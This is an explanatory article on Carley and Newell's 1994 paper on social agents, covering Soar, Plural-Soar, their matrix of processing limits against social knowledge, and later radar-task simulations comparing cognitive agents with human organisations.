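# Kathleen Carley and Allen Newell's "The Nature of the Social Agent"

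## Soar and simulated organisations at Carnegie Mellon before the paper

"The Nature of the Social Agent" is a paper by the sociologist Kathleen Carley and the computer scientist Allen Newell, published in the *Journal of Mathematical Sociology* in 1994. Carley and Newell asked what a person, or a program standing in for a person, must have to count as a social agent, meaning one whose behaviour depends on other agents and on what it knows about them. They answered with a matrix that sorts agents by their limits in processing information and by how much they know about their social surroundings. The paper grew out of work at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on Soar, a program that models the individual mind, and on simulated organisations, programs in which several artificial agents share a job.

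### The two authors

Carley studied organisations, often by simulating them. In the early 1990s she published on how to design organisations that can cope with communication breakdowns, and on how staff turnover affects their learning.

Newell, born in 1927, was a founder of artificial intelligence, but he too began by studying organisations. Herbert Simon, his friend for forty years and collaborator for nearly twenty, describes this early work in a memoir, *Allen Newell* (1997). At the RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank with Air Force contracts, Newell co-wrote two reports that tried to base organisation theory on axioms. During a six-week visit to the Munitions Board in Washington, he saw how far such models were from real offices. He turned to laboratory experiments on small groups, found those unsatisfying too, and in 1952 helped to build a full-scale simulation of an air-defence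 early warning station, where crews watched imitation radar screens and decided when to send up planes. According to Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), the laboratory taped all the telephone calls between crew members to study how they reached decisions.

A talk on a pattern-recognising program in the autumn of 1954 changed Newell's plans, and from then on he worked on simulating individual thought. With Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw he wrote the Logic Theorist, which proved its first theorem in August 1956. He received his doctorate for this work from a school of industrial administration. The paper with Carley took him back to an early interest. He died of cancer on 19 July 1992, before it was published. His *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (1992) lists it as a 1991 paper under review.

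### Bounded rationality

Both Soar and the 1994 paper rest on Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people pursue their goals with limited knowledge and limited ability to compute. They therefore look at a few options and stop when they find one that will do, whereas the decision maker in textbook accounts of rational choice surveys all the options, works out what each would bring and takes the best. Simon had begun by studying how administrators decide, and Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, a history of the field, observe that most of his later ideas go back to decisions in organisations.

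Newell's 1955 design for a chess program is an example of the idea. No computer could examine every line of play, so the design included a level of aspiration. Once the program found a move that reached this level, it could stop searching and settle for that "good enough" move.

In a 1983 book on how people use computers, Newell and two former students, Stuart Card and Thomas Moran, wrote out what one would need to know in order to predict what a person will do. Ludwig (2005), in *Psychologically Inspired Symbolic Cognitive Architectures*, reproduces the formula:

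Goals + Task + Operators + Inputs + Knowledge + Processing-limits = Behavior

The plus signs list ingredients and do not mean addition. "Operators" are the actions open to the person. Knowledge and processing limits appear as separate terms, which is the important point for the social agent. A stock clerk may fail to find an item because nobody told the clerk which shelf it was on, or because the clerk was told and forgot. These two problems need different remedies. The two axes of the 1994 matrix keep a similar separation.

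### How Soar works

Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of mechanisms for memory, decision and learning that researchers can use to model many different tasks. Newell and two of his students, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, began it around 1980. Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom sum up the approach as "behavior = architecture × content" in *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition* (1996). The architecture does nothing until a modeller adds knowledge of some domain, and the same mechanisms must work for baseball, algebra and cooking dinner.

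Soar treats every task as movement through a *problem space*, which consists of possible states and *operators* that turn one state into another. A state is a collection of features with values, such as "strikes: 0". The agent starts from an initial state and applies operators until it reaches a state that satisfies its goal. Long-term memory holds the agent's general knowledge as *production rules*, each with an "if" part that lists conditions and a "then" part that makes or suggests a change. Working memory holds what the agent currently takes to be true, including the current goal, problem space, state and operator.

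Each decision cycle has two phases. In the first, called elaboration, all the rules whose conditions match working memory fire in parallel. Their changes can trigger more rules, so the firing continues in waves until nothing further matches. The rules can change the features and values of the state directly, but they can influence the choice of the next operator only through proposals and preferences. In the second phase, a fixed procedure that contains no knowledge of the subject matter uses the preferences to make a single change, usually the choice of the next operator. This choice is delayed so that the agent commits itself only after using everything it can recall in that situation.

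Lehman and colleagues describe a baseball pitcher choosing a throw. He perceives that he is standing on the pitcher's mound, and a rule sets the goal of getting the batter out. Another rule proposes pursuing that goal in a problem space called Pitch, where the operators are throws. When a new batter steps up, a rule adds to the state that this batter is left-handed and not yet out. That triggers two rules at once, one proposing a curve ball against any batter and the other a fast ball against left-handers. Together, the two proposals trigger a rule that ranks the curve ball higher. No other rule matches, so elaboration ends and the decision procedure selects the curve ball. In the next cycle, a rule that matches the selected operator sends a command to the motor system to make the throw.

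Without the rule that ranks the two throws, the procedure has two proposals and no ground for choosing between them, a condition known as an *impasse*. Soar creates a subgoal to resolve the tie, and another rule proposes pursuing it in a different problem space, Recall. Recall's operators copy features of the present situation into its own state, one at a time and in random order. Once the copied features include both the left-handed batter and the windy weather, they match a stored memory of an earlier game, in which a fast ball under those conditions ended in a home run for the other side. An evaluation operator turns this memory into a preference for the curve, which breaks the tie, and the pitcher throws it.

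Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes three kinds of impasse. An impasse arises when operators tie, when no rule proposes an operator, or when the agent has selected an operator but cannot carry it out at once. In each case Soar creates a subgoal with its own problem space, and subgoals can stack several deep. If a decision becomes possible at a higher level in the meantime, Soar makes it and removes all the subgoals below. Newell had learned the need for this from the General Problem Solver, a program he wrote with Simon and Shaw in the late 1950s, which tended to create one subgoal after another without its upper levels being able to regain control.

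Soar also learns from each impasse. It identifies the features of the original situation that contributed to the result and stores them, with the result, as a new rule, or *chunk*. The pitcher's chunk is to prefer the curve ball if both throws are on offer, the batter is left-handed and the day is windy. The next time those conditions hold, the rule fires at once and no impasse occurs. Lehman and colleagues accept that such a chunk may be an overgeneralisation, since it rests on a single memory of a bad outcome. In the early 1990s, chunking was Soar's only built-in way to learn. Later versions have separate memories for facts and for past episodes, and can learn from reward.

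The example also shows how rationality is bounded in Soar. The pitcher remembered the windy game but could not use that memory while working in Pitch, because nothing there called it up. A Soar agent acts rationally on the knowledge its situation evokes, which may be much less than it has. Its long-term memory is less limited than a person's because it only grows, and the agent forgets only in the sense that a new rule can keep an old one from firing.

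Other people hardly figure in this account. Lehman and colleagues mention that the catcher, a teammate, might signal which pitch to throw, and that the signal could settle the tie before the pitcher has searched his memory. But the pitcher would perceive the signal and hold it in working memory as another feature with a value, like the wind. The architecture has no special mechanism for colleagues, orders or promises. By the equation above, everything social about a Soar agent has to come from content that somebody writes.

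### From milliseconds to months

Newell argued in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), a book based on his 1987 Harvard lectures, that psychology had many small theories, each devised to explain one regularity without having to fit with the rest. He wanted a single set of mechanisms for all of cognition and offered Soar as one candidate.

Newell arranged human action by how long it takes, with each level roughly ten times longer than the one below, and grouped the levels into four bands. The durations below follow the version of the scale in MacKenzie (2026), *Looking Back to the Future*, which adds a fifth, historical band above the other four.

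| Band | Scale in seconds | In everyday units |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² | 0.1 to 10 milliseconds |
| Cognitive | 10⁻¹ to 10¹ | 0.1 to 10 seconds |
| Rational | 10² to 10⁴ | minutes to hours |
| Social | 10⁵ to 10⁷ | days to months |

A single neuron operates in around a millisecond. Recalling the name of one's dog takes about a tenth of a second, in Ludwig's example, and pressing a button takes about one second. Soar's decision cycles belong in the cognitive band, and long chains of them should produce the goal-directed behaviour of the rational band.

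Most of the evidence in the book comes from that middle region. Newell applied Soar to quick responses to a stimulus, typing, syllogisms, puzzles in which letters stand for digits, and understanding simple sentences. The table of contents listed by the bookseller TextbookRush shows a section on the social band in the last chapter, "Along the Frontiers", alongside sections on the biological band and the role of applications. The social band was a direction for future work on Soar, which had no social models yet comparable to its models of typing or puzzle-solving. Newell's précis of the book also cites Leon Festinger's 1954 theory of social comparison, one of the two social theories that Carley and Newell examined in the 1994 paper.

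The step upwards may not work, because a theory can get every tenth of a second right and still be useless for predicting what happens over a month. The psychologist John Anderson addressed this problem for education in *Spanning seven orders of magnitude* (2002). Laboratory effects last tens of milliseconds, while worthwhile learning takes tens of hours. Anderson distinguished three claims: that learning in the social band reduces to learning in the bands below, that attention to the lower bands can improve teaching, and that cognitive models can connect the bands. The second could be true even if the first were false. Newell's programme for the social band needed something close to the third, and the way to test it was to have several Soar agents work on one job.

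### Plural-Soar

Carley, Newell and their colleagues J. Kjaer-Hansen and Michael Prietula did this in a system called Plural-Soar, described in a 1992 book chapter. The agents work in a warehouse, where they fill orders by finding the right items in various storage places. One agent could do the job alone, but with several, the result depends on how they coordinate and what they tell one another. An agent that has seen an item can save another agent the search by telling it where the item is.

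The US National Science Foundation funded the project with a grant of $191,281 from August 1991 to July 1994. According to the summary in the grants database Grantome, the researchers wanted to find out which ways of coordinating work best for intelligent agents that can learn, and under what conditions. They planned to vary the agents' training, the type and amount of information they shared, and the complexity of the task. They also planned to have human subjects do a real version of the warehouse job, to test the simulation against people. The design called for one computer per agent. At the time of the award, a prototype had shown that the approach was feasible, but the team still had to extend it to all aspects of the task and make it run on several machines.

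The chapter included a list of what an artificial agent needs if it is to replace a human being in a social simulation. Holme and Tsvetkova reproduce it:

| Area | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Perception and action | perceives the environment; handles objects; moves to different locations |
| Memory | for locations, people and the task |
| Instruction | can be incomplete |
| Task analysis | breaks the task down; coordinates its own subtasks |
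| Communication | asks and answers questions; gives and receives commands; talks to one individual or to a group |
| Social analysis | has models of other agents; has a model of the organisation |

Holme and Tsvetkova report that the team had achieved everything on the list except social analysis. The list comes from the four-author chapter on Plural-Soar, but their table credits it to "Carley and Newell", so readers could confuse it with the 1994 paper. It lists abilities, whereas the later matrix arranges whole agents along two axes.

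Plural-Soar had several agents that communicated with each other, but little of what makes up Newell's social band. An agent could remember people, ask one of them a question and obey a command. It had no model of what another agent knew or was trying to do, or of the organisation they both belonged to. Fetching items from a warehouse also takes only minutes, which puts the task in the rational band even when five agents do it together.

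Prietula and Carley continued with the warehouse, and in 1994 they published experiments that varied the agents' memory and ability to communicate. The team had already built both of these items on the list.

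## The 1994 paper and its matrix of agents

Plural-Soar's agents lacked models of their colleagues and of the organisation. To add them, a programmer would need to know what the models should contain and how much social behaviour an agent would show without them. Carley and Newell asked the more general question of what it takes for an agent to be social, and presented their answer at an annual meeting of the American Sociological Association in Washington.

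### Subtracting the individual

Carley and Newell called their target the Model Social Agent, an agent complete enough to stand in for a person in social science theories and simulations. They took away from this agent whatever theories of individual cognition, such as Soar, could already explain. What remained should be the specifically social part. They called their table a fractionation matrix; fractionation is the chemists' term for separating a mixture into portions.

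Subtracting what a theory of cognition covers, and looking for social behaviour in what is left, misses behaviour that depends on both individual limits and other people. A short memory is an individual limit, for example, but it is also one reason why people take minutes at meetings and ask colleagues what was agreed. The matrix allows for such combinations because it varies limits and social knowledge separately. It has five steps of limits and six of social knowledge, which gives thirty combinations. Limits accumulate down the table and social knowledge accumulates across it, so the Model Social Agent, which has all the limits and all the knowledge, belongs in the far corner.

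### From the omnipotent agent to the emotional one

The axis of processing limits starts with the *omnipotent agent*, which knows everything relevant to its task and can do whatever the task requires. No such agent exists, but it is a useful baseline, because any behaviour that first appears in a more limited agent must have something to do with the abilities that agent lacks. Gazendam and Jorna (1998), in *Theories about architecture and performance of multi-agent systems*, order their own classification the other way, from simple agents to advanced ones. Their simplest agent, like an ant crossing sand, perceives and reacts but has no inner picture of the world, and their more advanced agents gain representations and autonomy. That order suits an engineer deciding what to build next, but Carley and Newell's is better for finding out why people need each other.

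The *rational agent* has its own goals and knowledge, and it makes perfect use of what it knows, though its knowledge may be incomplete. Newell had described this kind of agent in 1982 with his principle of rationality, which Gazendam and Jorna paraphrase as the belief that a person will take the actions that reach the person's goals. For Newell, knowledge is whatever an observer has to ascribe to the agent to compute its behaviour from that principle. The calculation does not include memory or speed, so if a rational clerk goes to the wrong shelf, the clerk must have lacked some information.

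A *boundedly rational agent*, in Simon's sense, can also fail to use what it knows. This description is still loose because it doesn't specify which facts the agent will overlook. A *cognitive agent* has the particular limits of a specified architecture, such as the one that kept Soar's pitcher from using his memory of the windy game. In *On the Evolution of Social and Organizational Networks*, Carley (1999) argued that a theory has to specify the agents' precise capabilities and knowledge, and that remarking that humans are boundedly rational is not enough. She held that a theory can predict more when its specification is more detailed.

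The last step adds feelings and gives the *emotional-cognitive agent*. Anger or embarrassment can change which goal seems urgent and make someone do a familiar job badly. This step is slightly odd on an axis of limits, because fear can also make a person react faster. But like the earlier steps, it takes the agent further from calmly using everything it knows.

### From a task done alone to a society with a past

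The other axis describes what the agent's mental model contains. In a *non-social task*, the model covers only the job and the physical surroundings. With *multiple agents*, it also includes others with their own knowledge and goals. *Real-time interaction* adds timing, because the others act while the agent is still thinking and a good answer can come too late.

*Social structure* brings in groups, ranks and positions. A position is distinct from the person who holds it. Someone who knows that the shift supervisor can approve overtime, and not just that Maria can, will still know whom to ask once Maria leaves. *Social goals* are goals that an agent has as a member of a group, and they may conflict with its private ones. *Culture and history* supply norms, customs and a shared past, so the same request may be polite in one warehouse and rude in another.

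All of this affects behaviour through what the agent believes. Carley wrote that culture constrains an individual's actions only as that individual perceives it. In the small hypothetical company she used as an example, Larry wrongly believes that Chuck knows about marketing. Larry will therefore take marketing questions to Chuck, and a model that contained only the true distribution of knowledge could not explain why. Gazendam and Jorna similarly advised programmers not to represent the organisation as a separate object in a simulation and, where it had to be represented, to put it in the minds of the agents.

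### Why limits and knowledge have to come together

Carley and Newell's central claim is that limited capabilities and an enriched model of its situation together make an agent social. Carley later restated the point about limits, writing that cognitive limitations create the need to act and that an omniscient agent has no reason to ask questions or gather information. But how an agent responds to its limits also depends on what it knows and the context it is in. Carley also cited the 1994 paper for the point that interaction is the basic social act, without which there is no social behaviour.

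The warehouse from Plural-Soar can illustrate this, though the details here are invented. A clerk has to find an item that is equally likely to be on any of ten shelves, and checking a shelf takes one minute. An omnipotent clerk knows the right shelf and fetches the item in one minute. Having colleagues in the building doesn't change this, since asking them would only add time.

Suppose instead that the clerk is rational but does not know where the item is. Alone, the clerk needs 5.5 minutes on average, which is the mean of the numbers from one to ten. With a colleague nearby there is another option. Asking takes a minute, and the colleague knows the answer with probability *p*. If the colleague knows, the clerk needs one more minute to fetch the item, and otherwise has to search as before. The expected time is therefore

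1 + *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 5.5 = 6.5 − 4.5*p* minutes.

This is less than 5.5 whenever *p* is greater than 2/9, or about 22 per cent. The clerk now has a reason to speak to someone, which required two changes, a gap in the clerk's knowledge and a colleague to ask.

A boundedly rational clerk will not work out *p* for everyone on the shift, and may simply ask the first person who seems likely enough to know. A clerk who knows something about the social structure can do better by asking whoever is in charge of that aisle, without needing to know anything about that person as an individual. Knowing about the position makes up for lacking the time and memory to study each colleague. Morgan, Joseph and Carley later built a simulation on a related idea in *The Power of Social Cognition*.

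Habit and feeling affect the agents further down the table. A cognitive clerk may walk to the item's old shelf because an old rule fires before the clerk recalls the new information, or may lose track of a question when someone interrupts. An emotional-cognitive clerk may ask despite being embarrassed because the team is behind, or may keep quiet because newcomers in that warehouse do not bother senior staff.

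| | Non-social task | Multiple agents | Real-time interaction | Social structure | Social goals | Culture and history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Omnipotent** | goes straight to the item | still has no reason to ask | | | | |
| **Rational** | searches shelf by shelf | asks if *p* is above 2/9 | | | | |
| **Boundedly rational** | tries the likeliest shelves | asks someone likely enough to know | | asks whoever runs the aisle | | |
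| **Cognitive** | goes to the old shelf by habit | | loses the question when interrupted | | | |
| **Emotional-cognitive** | | | | | asks despite embarrassment, for the team | keeps quiet in front of senior staff |

The row and column headings are the steps of the matrix. The entries are illustrative, and many of the thirty cells are blank.

The example also shows why it is hard to tell from outside which cell an agent is in. A clerk who never asks questions may know every shelf, may be alone in the building, or may be afraid of looking foolish. Carley describes the relation between knowledge and action as many-to-one, so an observer cannot infer the knowledge from the action. To find out which explanation is right, the observer would have to change the situation, for example by moving the stock overnight. A clerk who had known every shelf would then start asking questions, while a frightened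 one would still say nothing.

### The objection from rational agents

Game theory seems to contradict the claim that social behaviour depends on limits. Its players are usually perfectly rational, yet they signal, bargain and cooperate without forgetting anything or making mistakes. This raises the question of what the lower rows of the matrix contribute.

One reply, which works well for signalling, is that private information is itself a limit. In the economist Michael Spence's model of the job market, able workers take a costly degree because employers cannot observe ability directly. If employers could observe it, they would not need the degree as evidence. Spence's workers and employers are rational but not omnipotent, so they belong in the second row of the matrix and already have one limit.

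The reply covers most bargaining behaviour, but not all of it. In a standard model, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and each round of delay reduces its value to a fraction δ of what it was. If the players know everything about each other, the first proposes to keep 1/(1 + δ) of the sum and the second accepts at once. With δ at 0.9, the split is about 53 to 47. Bluffs and walkouts, which make sense when a player is unsure how badly the other side needs a deal, don't occur in this model. But even fully informed players interact, because one makes an offer and the other accepts it.

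Cooperation is the harder case. Suppose two clerks each have heavy crates to move every day. Helping takes the helper one minute and saves the other clerk five. If both help, each gains four minutes a day. A clerk who accepts help and gives none gains five minutes that day but gets no help afterwards. If δ now stands for how much a clerk values tomorrow's minutes relative to today's, continuing to help is worth 4/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth 5, so helping is at least as good as cheating whenever δ is at least 0.2. Even clerks who know all the facts and calculate perfectly will then help each other for as long as they expect to go on working together.

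Neither clerk lacks information, so the reply about private information does not apply. They need each other because neither can easily lift a crate alone. An omnipotent clerk would not have this limit either, but it is a physical one. The general claim still holds if "limited capabilities" includes what an agent can physically do. Carley's later wording, which attributes the need for action to cognitive limitations, is too narrow to cover the crates.

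To predict a colleague, a perfectly rational agent has to consider what the colleague expects of it, what the colleague thinks it expects, and so on. Gazendam and Jorna note that this recursion complicates modelling. In laboratory games where players win by guessing what others will guess, most people seem to reason only one to three steps ahead. Rational agents can be social, but the lower rows of the matrix are still needed because a model without them will often predict the wrong social behaviour.

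### Two social theories in the matrix

Carley and Newell then used the matrix to examine two existing theories, Festinger's Social Comparison Theory and Turner's Social Interaction Theory. The matrix can show which limits and social knowledge each theory's agent needs, and therefore where the agent's social action comes from. The placements below are based on the definitions of the two axes, not on Carley and Newell's own conclusions.

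In *A theory of social comparison processes*, Festinger extended an earlier theory of how groups influence opinions to cover abilities as well. He assumed that people have a drive to evaluate both. In Locke's (2014) summary of the theory, objective standards would be the most informative, but people can judge themselves against others when there are none. They prefer to use people who are similar to them. Someone who has just learned chess does not compare themselves with a grandmaster, since a beginner can learn almost nothing about their own ability from losing to one.

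An omnipotent agent would know its own ability and have no reason to compare itself with others. A rational agent without this knowledge could make the comparisons, and would even choose similar opponents because they are the most informative. Its mental model needs only some other agents and an estimate of how well each performs. The core of the theory therefore fits the rational row and the column for multiple agents, close to the non-social end of the table. The agent acts socially because it lacks information, and it uses other people to measure its own ability. Locke accepts that comparison can have non-social causes but insists that the comparison itself is social behaviour. The two statements are compatible, since a clerk who asks a colleague about a shelf also does something social for a non-social reason.

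Other parts of Festinger's theory require a more complex agent. A purely rational agent would evaluate itself only when the result could help with a decision, but in Festinger's theory people have a standing drive to evaluate themselves. They may also become hostile towards those with whom they stop comparing themselves, if further comparison would be unpleasant, which requires an emotional agent. Pressure to agree grows with the importance of the group, so the agent must know which group it belongs to and how much that group matters. *Social Comparison Processes*, an encyclopedia article, links the theory to research on reference groups, the groups against which people judge themselves. These requirements place the theory in the bottom row of the matrix, in the column for social structure.

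In *A Theory of Social Interaction* (1988), the sociologist Jonathan Turner divides interaction into three kinds of process. Motivational processes drive people to interact because they need to feel included in a group, to find others predictable and trustworthy, to have their idea of themselves confirmed, and to avoid anxiety. In interactional processes, people signal to each other, interpret the signals and work out which role each of them is playing. Structuring processes make encounters repeatable, as people sort situations into types and settle into norms, rituals and routines.

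Turner's agent needs much more of the matrix from the start. Anxiety and the need for inclusion put it in the emotional-cognitive row. Signalling and interpreting happen in real time, roles require some knowledge of social structure, and norms and rituals bring in culture and history. The agent is therefore close to the Model Social Agent. Only the column for social goals is doubtful, because a person may want to be included in a group for entirely private reasons.

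Turner's theory also differs from Festinger's in the source of social action. More information about the world would remove much of the reason Festinger's people have for comparing themselves with others. Turner's people want to belong, and they could not satisfy that wish by themselves however much they knew. A programmer could write the core of Festinger's theory with a list of agents, a number for each agent's ability and a rule for choosing whom to look at, but writing Turner's would require deciding what it means for a program to feel left out.

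## Experiments on how much cognition a simulated agent needs, from 1998

If the matrix is right, changing the processing limits of a group's members should change how the group behaves, even if their task and colleagues stay the same. Carley, Prietula and Lin (1998) tested this in *Design Versus Cognition* by giving the same task to small organisations staffed by several kinds of simulated agent, and then by people. They cited the 1994 paper for the view that an agent's limits come from both its cognitive architecture and its position in the organisation.

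### The radar task

The organisation has to decide whether each aircraft it detects is friendly, neutral or hostile. An aircraft has nine characteristics, such as speed and range, each with a value of 1, 2 or 3. The aircraft is friendly if the values add up to less than 17, neutral if the total is from 17 to 19, and hostile if it is more than 19. Nobody can see the total, because each of the nine analysts sees only three characteristics and makes a recommendation from those.

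Carley and colleagues compared four designs. In a team, the analysts' recommendations count as votes and the majority wins. In a hierarchy, a supervisor decides from the recommendations without seeing the aircraft. Each had a "blocked" version, where groups of three analysts see the same three characteristics, and a "distributed" version, where no two analysts see the same set. In both versions, three analysts see each characteristic.

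Three of the simulated agents are simple. The *procedural* agent adds up the values it sees, applies a fixed rule and learns nothing. The *experiential* agent counts how often each answer was right for each pattern it has met, and picks the answer with the highest count. The *guessing* agent keeps the same counts but picks each answer with probability proportional to its count. If a pattern has meant friendly 50% of the time, neutral 30% and hostile 20%, the experiential agent always answers "friendly" and is right half the time, while the guessing agent is right 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time.

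The fourth agent, Radar-Soar, was built in Soar. It stores individual past problems with the feedback it got on them, finds the best matches to a new problem and chooses among them partly at random. The human subjects worked one at a time on a Macintosh. Subjects playing analysts went first, and the researchers then showed their recommendations to subjects playing supervisors, so the members of a human "organisation" never met. All the organisations faced the same 30 aircraft in the same order. The table gives the percentage they classified correctly.

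| Agent | Team, blocked | Team, distributed | Hierarchy, blocked | Hierarchy, distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 81.7 | 85.0 | 81.7 | 85.0 |
| Experiential | 88.3 | 85.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Guessing | 78.3 | 71.7 | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Radar-Soar | 73.3 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| People | 50.0 | 56.7 | 46.7 | 55.0 |

People found this hard. Under Carley and colleagues' rule, about 45% of all possible aircraft are neutral, although they describe the three answers as equally likely. Someone who always answered "neutral" would therefore score about 45% on average, not far below the human organisations.

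The procedural agents did well because adding up the values is most of the solution, and agents can learn little more than that from thirty examples. They also scored the same in teams and hierarchies, since a supervisor who follows the majority reaches the same answer as a vote. Carley and colleagues concluded that on this task, making agents more adaptive or more generally intelligent tended to lower the organisation's performance.

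The best design depended on who worked in it. People did best in a distributed team and worst in a blocked hierarchy, whereas guessing agents did best in a blocked team and worst in a distributed hierarchy. A manager who used guessing agents to plan an office for people would therefore choose a blocked team, when people do better in a distributed one. The human evidence is weak, though, because people's best and worst designs differed by only three aircraft in thirty.

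Simple agents sometimes came close to the human scores. In hierarchies, the experiential agents scored within 1.7 and 5 points of people, but in teams they were more accurate than people by 38 and 28 points. Carley and colleagues suggested that a simple agent may be enough where a chain of command filters the information. None of the simulated agents, including Radar-Soar, reproduced which aircraft people got right or wrong.

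### Organisations in a crisis

The same researchers also used the simple agents to simulate whole organisations. From academic and news accounts they collected 69 cases of organisations facing a technological crisis, including the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner. They built a simulated counterpart for each, with the same structure, access to information, training and main operating problem, such as missing staff. They then rated performance from 1 (low) to 3 (high), basing the real organisations' ratings on how severe the crisis was compared with how severe it could have been.

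| | Separate jobs, acting on experience | Separate jobs, following procedures | Overlapping jobs, acting on experience | Overlapping jobs, following procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 2.30 | 1.40 | 2.45 | 1.60 |
| Real | 2.10 | 1.42 | 2.64 | 1.80 |

The simulation put the four groups in the right order. It also reproduced a reversal in which procedures worked best in the radar experiment but badly in a crisis. One likely reason is that some outcomes were much more common than others in most of the real cases, which an agent can learn from experience but a fixed rule doesn't account for.

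The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers ranked the simulated organisations and called the bottom 28 low, the next 31 moderate and the top 10 high, to match the numbers in the real sample. The overall averages were therefore bound to be similar, and only the differences between groups test the model. A second comparison, of teams with hierarchies, has identical figures for simulated and real organisations to two decimal places. This is probably a copying error, since these figures imply scores that add up to 68 for the real organisations that followed procedures, while the scores in the table above add up to 70.

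Carley and colleagues concluded that models with simple agents can predict how whole organisations perform, but that modelling small groups requires more accurate models of cognition. They did not know whether a perfect model of each individual would give a perfect model of the organisation.

### The same task with CLARION agents

Sun and Naveh (2004), in *Simulating Organizational Decision-Making Using a Cognitively Realistic Agent Model*, repeated the radar task with agents built on CLARION, a cognitive architecture that learns on two levels. The lower level is a neural network that adjusts its connections after feedback on each answer, and it is meant to resemble skill that a person cannot put into words. The upper level consists of explicit rules. The agent tries more general versions of a rule and adopts one if its record is good enough. One such rule was to ignore the fourth input and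 call an aircraft hostile if all the others were high.

After 4,000 rounds of training, CLARION teams scored 53.2% in the blocked version and 59.3% in the distributed one, while CLARION hierarchies scored 45.0% and 49.4%. Across the four designs, CLARION's scores differ from the human scores by an average of 3.3 points, compared with 12.1 for Radar-Soar, 17.1 for the guessing agents, 18.3 for the experiential agents and 31.3 for the procedural agents. Like people, CLARION agents did better with distributed information, while Radar-Soar did ten points worse with it in both structures.

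This is the best evidence from the radar task that a more realistic agent gives a more realistic organisation, but it has two weaknesses. First, the human scores come from 30 aircraft, while CLARION's come from the last 1,000 of its 4,000 rounds. People bring years of experience to an experiment, so some extra training is fair, but it's hard to say how much. Sun and Naveh also reported results after 100 and 20,000 rounds, and the close match comes from stopping at 4,000. Second, CLARION's advantage is confined to teams. In hierarchies, the experiential agents of 1998 scored 45.0% and 50.0%, almost exactly the same as CLARION, using only a table of counts.

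Sun and Naveh then varied the settings inside the agents. Learning speed and the share of decisions left to the neural network both had a large effect on performance, while randomness in the agents' choices had no significant effect. How readily the agents generalised a rule also mattered, and early in training its effect depended on whether they worked in a team or a hierarchy. A modeller could therefore leave out some details of cognition on this task without much loss, but would have trouble knowing in advance which ones.

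### Simple agents or realistic ones

Most agent-based models, which simulate group behaviour as the result of individual agents' actions, used highly simplified agents with little attention to individual cognition. Sun and Naveh wanted to counteract this trend. In *From Factors to Actors*, a review of agent-based models in sociology, Macy and Willer (2001) had recommended keeping the models simple.

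Their best reason is that a simple model lets a researcher trace a result to its cause. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, red and green agents live on a board and move to an empty square if too few of their neighbours share their colour. Strong segregation tends to develop even if the agents prefer a mixed neighbourhood. Since the agents follow a single rule, the pattern must come from that rule and the board. If the agents also had moods, memories and careers, any of these might be responsible. Macy and Willer warned that a model can become as hard to interpret as the society it represents, and that simulating loses much of its value if researchers need advanced statistics to separate the causes. Sun and Naveh had a mild form of this problem when they tested CLARION's settings, because they had to run significance tests on their own program.

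Macy and Willer accepted that forecasting and training usually need realistic assumptions, but they defended simplicity for thought experiments about how a social pattern could arise. They also appealed to Simon, who held that people's behaviour looks complex largely because their environment is. Simon's idea of bounded rationality is also the starting point for Soar, so his work can support either side.

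The best opposing argument is that a pattern may result from how the agents think. Macy and Willer's own review describes an example in which Andreas Flache and Rainer Hegselmann placed agents on a grid where they could move and ask their neighbours for help. Agents that calculated ahead formed one large mixed cluster, with the wealthiest in the middle and the needier in rings around them. Agents that learned from experience split into separate clusters by class. A researcher who had tried only the calculating agents could easily have concluded that the situation itself produces mixed clusters.

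Carley took up the dispute in a 2002 lecture, weighing a model's transparency against how closely it resembles people. The 1998 results suggest that the right balance depends on the question, since a table of counts was enough for the crisis data but failed badly for small teams. A sensible compromise is to start with a simple agent, then rerun the same situation with a different one. If the result changes, the agents' cognition is part of the explanation.

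### Limits and errors in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, trained on huge amounts of text, to produce its words and actions. Nobody writes the rules that determine them, so the agent lacks most of the transparency that Macy and Willer wanted. The case for using one in social science depends on how closely it behaves like a person.

Parts of the older architectures have reappeared in these programs. A typical agent program repeatedly prompts the model for an action, carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, much as Soar goes through its decision cycles. Many also divide tasks into subtasks and keep separate stores for facts and past events. Other parts are weaker or missing. Soar drops its subgoals as soon as a decision becomes possible at a higher level, but a language-model agent can keep following a written plan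 after the reason for it has gone. Chunking usually has no close counterpart either, because the agent can save notes but solving a problem does not change the model itself.

None of these parts gives the agent a human memory. *CogBattery* (2026) compared 54 language models with people on standard psychological tests, including one in which they repeat a list of digits forwards or backwards. The models repeated nine digits forwards correctly 75% of the time, against 33% for people, but repeated three digits backwards correctly only 61% of the time, against 96% for people. The digits stayed visible to the models throughout, so forgetting cannot explain their failures. In another test, participants say whether an item matches the one two places earlier. The models wrongly reported a match for 33% of ordinary non-matching items, against 7% for people.

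Models and people tend to make different mistakes, even when they fail on the same list. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) examined wrong answers in a digit test and found that, in one condition, 87% of the models' wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's. A model might repeat an eleven-digit list correctly except for an 8 in place of a 0 near the middle, which is an unusual mistake for a person.

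One remedy is to tell the model to be forgetful, and another is to restrict its memory. *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (2026) tried both on programs that simulate a person answering questions about what they have heard. The models told to be forgetful did not match people's accuracy, and their accuracy barely rose when they heard something twice or fell when other material interfered. Some of the models with a built-in memory restriction reached human accuracy. This fits Newell's separation of knowledge from processing limits, because an instruction gives the model information about forgetting but still lets it use everything it has heard.

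The restricted models still made different mistakes from people. They tended to miss correct statements or choose "none of the above", while people also accepted plausible statements that were false. A model's overall accuracy correlated only weakly (0.31) with how closely the questions it tended to get wrong matched those people found hard. Carley and colleagues had the same problem in 1998, when their agents matched some average trends in people's results but not people's individual errors.

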